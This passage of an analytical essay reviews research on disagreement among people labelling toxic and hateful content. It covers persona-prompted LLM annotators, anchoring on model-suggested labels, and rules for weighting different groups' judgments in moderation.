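A developer can try to correct such a lean by describing an annotator in the prompt, which takes much less compute than training a model on demographic data. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested this with five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on five tasks. They asked each model how a person with certain attributes would rate a text, and tried every combination of the attributes in each dataset. The toxicity task had eight attributes, which made 255 combinations.

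On toxicity, four of the five models agreed more with the human annotators when the prompt included some of the annotator's attributes. Mistral's agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt mentioned LGBTQ status and political affiliation, and Qwen's rose from 0.157 to 0.294 with age, LGBTQ status and religion. No model did best with the full list of eight attributes. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no description of the annotator. On offensiveness, mentioning the annotator's age lowered Gemma's kappa from 0.248 to 0.152.

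The largest gains are probably overstated, because the researchers picked the best of many combinations after seeing the scores. Some combinations will score well by luck, and the full list of eight attributes had only one chance to do so. But luck can't fully explain why short descriptions did best. There are 70 ways to choose four attributes out of eight and only 28 ways to choose two, so four-attribute descriptions had more chances to score well by luck.

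Even the best kappas were low, and higher overall agreement doesn't show that a model has learned how groups differ. On toxicity, the most useful attributes tended to be ones whose groups reacted to many of the same words, so a description may have improved the model's labelling in general.

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* treats it as a fault instead of a goal when a model's labels change with the identity it is assigned. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) gave 17 models comments from a new dataset of 5,000 Bangla comments and told each model that it was an annotator with a particular identity. They then changed only the identity and counted how often the label changed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, switching from "Female" to "Not Female" changed 0.86% of labels. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, switching from "Journalist" to "Not Journalist" changed 31.45%. Larger models were not reliably more stable,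 and none met the researchers' standard for a "human-like" annotator.

A change of nearly a third is worrying if a developer wants one label under one policy, since an irrelevant detail in the prompt could decide whether a comment counts as hate. But if journalists and other people judge comments differently, some labels should change when a model imitates them. Hasan and colleagues compared the models with a single label from three graduate students, so we can't tell from their data which changes matched real differences between groups. Stable labels can also be inaccurate. Qwen 2.5 7B rarely changed its answers about women, but its F1 score in that category was only 0.41.

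### When people check a model's labels

Many projects keep people involved by asking them to check a model's labels. Munir and colleagues found in their review that this is becoming more common, and they warn that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible label than to do the extra work of disagreeing. This is a form of anchoring, in which the first information people see influences their later judgments. People don't accept every label, though. In an experiment in *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators complained that a model's labels were too broad and depended too much on particular words.

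Anchoring on a model's suggested label can hide disagreement before anyone records it. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a comment toxic on their own. A model suggests "toxic", and half of the other annotators go along with it. Now 80% say "toxic", and the chance that two annotators agree rises from 52% to 68%. The dataset looks more reliable, although the annotators would still have split 60 to 40 without the suggestion.

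The same labels can then make the model look more accurate than it is, a problem that *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) investigates. If people working alone would disagree with a model on 30 of 100 comments, but accept its suggestion on half of those when they see it, the model will appear 85% accurate instead of 70%. Munir and colleagues also warn that new models may learn from labels that earlier models suggested and people only spot-checked.

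A project can measure anchoring by having some annotators label a random sample without seeing the model's suggestions, then comparing their labels with those made with suggestions. It can also ask people to record their own answer before seeing the model's.

### Where models can help

Models are still useful because they can rate text faster than people and spare them from reading the worst of it. The median DICES rater spent two minutes on each of the 350 conversations. At that pace, the 123 raters needed about 1,400 hours in total to rate conversations that people had designed to provoke unsafe replies. The smaller models in Naseem and colleagues' study took about half a second per prompt, so they could produce as many ratings in about six hours.

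Models can also be more consistent than people. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, people judging offence contradicted themselves on about a quarter of contested items. A model at its lowest temperature will usually give the same answer to the same prompt. This removes random mistakes, but a model that doesn't recognise a coded insult will miss it every time.

The evidence is strongest for using models on clear cases. Saakyan and colleagues trained a version of Gemma to separate texts that all quadrants considered safe from texts that all considered unsafe, and it reached an F1 score of roughly 0.85. Its score fell to 0.72 when it had to separate the safe texts from those that only one quadrant considered unsafe. The researchers recommend using such a model to choose which texts people from several cultures should rate.

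That is a sensible use, but the gain is modest. Half of the test items were culturally sensitive, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 0.67. The developer also needs labels from several cultures to train the model. Training a model to match its confidence to annotators' votes might also help it find disputed texts, but people would still have to supply those votes.

Most of these studies tested small or older models, and current ones may do better. A developer considering a newer model can test it on a few hundred texts, each labelled by several people from each relevant group who haven't seen the model's answers. The developer should report how often the model agrees with these people, separately for each group and for disputed texts.

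## When should disagreement be settled, and whose judgment should count?

A moderator who knows exactly how each group would judge a post still has to decide whether to keep or remove it. A model that predicts each group's labels can show who will object to the decision, but not whose objection should prevail. Fleisig and colleagues note that even models of many annotators usually produce a single final output, and that researchers have little to compare it with except the majority label.

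### One post under three rules

Suppose a post mocks the customs of a religious minority that makes up 12% of the population. Of its members, 70% call the post toxic. Of everyone else, 30% do. If a platform gives the minority's judgement a weight of *w*, then:

weighted share = *w* × 70% + (1 − *w*) × 30%

| Rule | Minority's weight | Weighted share | Decision at a threshold of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
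| Every person counts equally | 12% | 35% | keep |
| The two groups count equally | 50% | 50% | depends on how the platform treats ties |
| Only the minority counts | 100% | 70% | remove |

The minority needs at least half the weight to reach the threshold, which gives each member about seven times as much influence as anyone else. The threshold is also a choice. A platform with a threshold of one-third would remove this post under all three rules, and a platform with a threshold of three-quarters would keep it.

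Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) explain in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* that people who call for "diverse" annotators can have any of three rules in mind. A panel can mirror the population, as in a representative democracy. It can have equal numbers from each group, so that all participate equally. Or it can deliberately include more people from groups that society has shut out of important decisions.

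Gupta and colleagues built adjustable weights into their annotator model. For each target group, the weights on the annotators' groups add up to 1, and a developer can change them without retraining the model. The developer could favour the targeted group, treat all groups equally, follow a policy or favour people with relevant skills. Gupta and colleagues call this a normative choice that the data can't determine.

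### Equal votes

Giving everyone's judgment equal weight suits a rule that everyone has to live under. It doesn't require anyone to decide which groups are oppressed, and people can't gain influence by claiming to belong to one. Fleisig and colleagues agree that all members' views matter when a community sets its norms, but they add that people are not equally well informed and don't face equal consequences.

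A vote among annotators or moderators rarely represents the public equally, because some groups are more likely to take part. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated the effect using 16,221 Americans' ratings of 102,463 comments. They repeatedly drew a pool of 20 people with a chosen demographic make-up. For each comment rated by anyone in the pool, one pool member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. They then measured how much these removals lowered each group's average toxicity rating.

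With a mostly male pool, matched to Reddit's moderators on gender, age and education, perceived toxicity fell by 15.0% for men and 12.1% for women. With a pool that mirrored the US population, it fell by 14.9% for men and 17.5% for women, but Black people and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) people still saw the smallest reductions. LGB people saw reductions as large as other people's only when they made up about 40% of the pool.

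These results may exaggerate how much people protect their own group. Each comment had only about five ratings, so when an LGB person decided whether to remove a comment, the only toxicity rating from an LGB person was often their own. Someone who wants a comment removed has probably also rated it toxic, and the methods section doesn't mention excluding the person's own rating.

A second version of the simulation mostly avoids this problem. A typical pool had rated only about 600 of the comments, so this version used a model to predict the missing decisions and covered all the comments. With five-person votes, LGB people had to make up about 70% of the pool to get equal protection, and Black people had to make up about 60% to match White people. If the model's predictions are accurate, these results support the general pattern. But neither version counts the harmless comments that people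 lose when a pool removes more comments.

Counting every vote equally is hardest to defend when many voters share the prejudice in the post. Suppose half of the people outside the religious minority dislike that minority, and only 10% of them call the post toxic, compared with 50% of the other half. The two halves average out to the 30% in the example. Without the hostile half's votes, the overall share calling the post toxic rises from 35% to 54%, and the platform removes the post.

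To exclude those voters, the platform would need evidence of prejudice besides their votes on the post. A defender of equal votes could argue for a written policy on the grounds that democracies protect minorities mainly through rights that a majority can't easily override, and seldom through extra votes.

### More weight for the people a post is about

One argument for giving the minority's judgments more weight is that its members bear most of the harm. Another is that they understand the post better. These arguments are separate because a post can hurt people who understand it no better than anyone else, and a historian can recognise an old slur without being hurt by it.

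The argument from knowledge draws on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy which holds that marginalised people can, at least in some contexts, understand social institutions better than the people who benefit from them. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga apply this to hate speech, where likely victims may notice demeaning terms that the majority uses without a thought. They stress that researchers have to test for this advantage in each context. They also say that belonging to a group makes someone more likely to develop a standpoint, but that the person also has to engage with the issues. The demographic group an annotator reports at recruitment is therefore weak evidence of expertise.

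Suppose a post alludes to a massacre, and few people outside the targeted group recognise the allusion. If only 30% of outsiders call the post toxic even after the platform explains it, the case for giving group members' judgments extra weight has to rest mainly on who bears the harm.

Disagreement within the target group is a problem for both arguments. Three randomly chosen members of the minority would vote to keep the post 22% of the time. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found much more disagreement about reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves as a sign of solidarity or pride. Twenty-one Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators judged posts containing slurs against their own communities, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.06 and 0.21 when averaged over all the questions, and between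 0.17 and 0.20 on whether a moderation system should report a post written by a member of the group.

The annotators had no training, some questions were hard to answer without context, and the researchers recruited through networks for people in AI. The figures can't show how divided these communities are as a whole, but they do show that recruiting from the target group doesn't guarantee a consistent answer.

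The annotators also judged many posts differently depending on whether they imagined the author as a member of the group. For the slur against Black people, the average gap between Perspective API's score and the share of annotators who would report a post was 0.14 if the author was an outsider, but 0.42 if the author was Black. A platform that gives extra weight to members who object to a slur could silence other members who use it about themselves.

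Speech by one minority about another is even harder to judge. Suppose the post's author is a gay man mocking the religious minority's teaching on homosexuality, and only 10% of gay people call it toxic. If only the religious minority's judgments count, the platform removes the post. If the two minorities count equally and nobody else counts, the share calling it toxic is 40% and the post stays. If a cleric replies that homosexuality is a sin, gay people become the target, and only their judgments count under a target-only rule. Standpoint theory can't easily settle such a dispute, because it compares marginalised groups with dominant ones. Gupta and colleagues use weights that don't depend on the author's group, though they suggest adding it to the model.

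### A written policy

Under a written policy, the platform decides in advance what to remove, and trained raters apply the rule instead of voting on their personal reactions. The policy might allow mockery of beliefs but ban claims that believers are subhuman. The platform would then keep the post about customs even if 70% of the minority objected, and remove a post calling believers vermin even if the majority found it funny. Users can read the rule, predict most decisions and argue for a change. Fleisig and colleagues similarly argue that an explicit choice about labelling is easier to contest than an unexamined majority vote.

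But someone has to write the policy, so the question of whose judgement counts comes up again. A prejudiced author can bias every later decision, and a rule can miss coded insults invented after it was written.

Moderators also apply the same rules differently. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies of Reddit moderators. Two moderators reviewing the same comment disagreed 13% of the time in one study and 23% in the other. Moderators' answers differed from what had actually happened to the comments 28% and 26% of the time, respectively. Röttger and colleagues' annotators disagreed only 6.3% of the time under detailed guidelines, but live moderation also involves unfamiliar cases and rushed decisions.

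Venire is a tool that helps moderation teams settle disagreements by using a model of each moderator to find cases they are likely to disagree on. It recommends those cases for a panel vote and leaves the rest to one person. On a large toxicity dataset, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. With three people per panel, that would take about 1.7 votes per case instead of 3. When crowdworkers applied a real rule from a Reddit debating forum, Venire had to send 60% of cases to a panel, or 2.2 votes per case.

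### Separate settings for each user

A platform could also let each person decide what appears on their own screen, so that nobody overrules anyone else. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) proposes this kind of personalised moderation and treats every annotation as a valid expression of one person's perspective. If 1,000 readers mirror the population in the example, about 350 would have the post hidden and 650 would still see it.

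Personalisation works well for swearing and crude jokes, where most of the harm comes from reading them, but badly for a post that gives a family's address or urges people to attack a shop. If that post is hidden only from the minority, other people can still read it and act on it, and members of the minority may not know about the threat. Prejudiced users could also choose settings that show them more abuse. Fleisig and colleagues argue that personalisation replaces the original dispute with one about when personalisation is appropriate.

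A platform can apply one rule to dangerous posts for everyone and let users choose their own settings for the rest. It can also put a warning over a disputed post instead of removing it. Readers can still click to see the post, so the author doesn't lose the whole audience.

### The case against consensus

Munir and colleagues give the broadest critique of settling labels by agreement. They reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences and argue that the field has fallen into a "consensus trap". They say projects filter out dissent as if it were measurement error, then treat the resulting higher agreement score as proof of quality.

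Chen and Lee object to the procedure as well as the results. Applying the same rule to every annotator can seem fair even when one group is repeatedly outvoted. Researchers can also exclude small groups before any vote by dropping categories with too few people. Chen and Lee did this themselves when they left out nonbinary respondents, about 1% of the sample, because there were too few to simulate.

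The review is better evidence that these practices exist than of how much damage they do. Its search terms included "epistemic justice", "positionality" and "perspectivism", so it was likely to find papers with similar concerns. It combined the papers' themes and did not estimate how often a majority vote gives a worse label than another rule. It emphasises that changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of toxicity decisions. That is a lot for a platform with millions of posts, though most decisions did not change.

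Munir and colleagues say that the right label for a subjective text is a distribution of people's experiences. But a moderator has to make a single decision about each text, and Munir and colleagues also recommend giving some people the power to decide. They want experts from the affected community to have a final veto over labels produced by a model. They also recommend that annotators discuss their reasons, and cite research on conflict zones in which disagreement about hate speech reached 71% and local experts resolved it through discussion.

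Discussion can also pressure people to conform. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite experiments in which people in socially uniform groups were less likely to voice dissent. Mixed groups did better on problems with correct answers, even though their members felt less comfortable and less certain. A project that uses discussion should therefore record everyone's answers before the discussion begins.

### Objections to keeping disagreement

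The most serious objection to perspectivism is that it legitimises prejudice. If every label is a valid perspective, so is the label of someone who calls a racist post harmless because they agree with it. Perspectivists can reply that keeping a label doesn't mean endorsing it. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes keeping individual labels in a dataset from also using disagreement in training and evaluation. A researcher with the individual labels can look for prejudice and discount it, while a majority vote can hide it.

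That reply works for storing labels but not for training on them. A model that learns from every label equally will also learn the prejudiced ones, so developers have to set limits on which disagreements they accept. Fleisig and colleagues criticise perspectivist work for often leaving those limits unstated. Adjustable weights don't remove the danger. Gupta and colleagues warn that a developer could deliberately use the weights they propose to favour privileged groups, and they ask developers to disclose the weights used.

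Group weights can also reduce people to categories. Estimating what "Black annotators" think treats a varied group as if its members all agreed. Xu and Jurgens add that when a model has little data about a small group, it may reproduce a stereotype of the group instead of its views. Developers can reduce this risk by using categories to check for unequal errors and by choosing experts for their experience. But they can't drop categories altogether, because they need them to find out whether a system fails one group more than others.

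Those categories come from personal data. Eight yes-or-no questions about identity allow 256 combinations, so in a pool of 1,000 annotators many people would have a unique combination. Someone who knows one of these people could then find that person's opinions about race or religion in a public dataset. Collecting only the attributes likely to affect the task reduces the risk, as does releasing broad groups instead of full profiles. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that even group membership can be sensitive.

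Perspectivism is also more expensive and may harm annotators. A project that recruited at random would need about 83 people per text to get ten members of the 12% minority. It could instead recruit ten members and ten others, then weight their answers to match the population, but with ten people per group, each group's share has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The people whom the abuse targets would also have to read it repeatedly. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that reading it may harm them most, although they may also be the best at recognising it. Sending them only disputed texts would limit the harm. So would letting them refuse work without a penalty, as Munir and colleagues recommend.

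Finally, people need predictable rules. Koshy and colleagues note that users may feel singled out when a platform removes their post but leaves similar ones up, and that inconsistency makes a community's norms harder to learn. This is a good argument against changing the weights from post to post, but not an argument for small majority votes. A majority vote among five people drawn at random from the whole population would remove the example post only 23% of the time. A published rule with fixed weights could be more predictable.

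### Choosing between settling, keeping and weighting

When disagreement is what Sirotkina calls resolvable, a project should settle it by supplying missing context, rewriting an unclear instruction or checking a fact. Settling is also better when one decision must apply to everyone, as with a threat or a published address. The platform then needs a written rule, a way to appeal and a panel for cases the rule doesn't settle.

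Keeping each annotator's label makes most sense when people will use a dataset for purposes its makers can't foresee, because later users can then choose their own rule for merging the labels. This doesn't extend to labels that quality checks have shown to be careless, or to personal details that could expose an annotator. It is reasonable for a product to leave room for disagreement, through personal settings or warnings, when the harm falls mainly on the reader.

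Giving one group extra weight needs a stronger justification, because it reduces everyone else's influence. The case is strongest when the group bears most of the harm or has shown that it knows something others don't, and its members mostly agree. The platform should choose the weights before it sees which posts they would remove, publish the weights, and report how decisions would change under equal votes. If the group is split nearly in half, giving it all the weight still leaves a near tie, and a warning over the post may be fairer than either side's preferred outcome.
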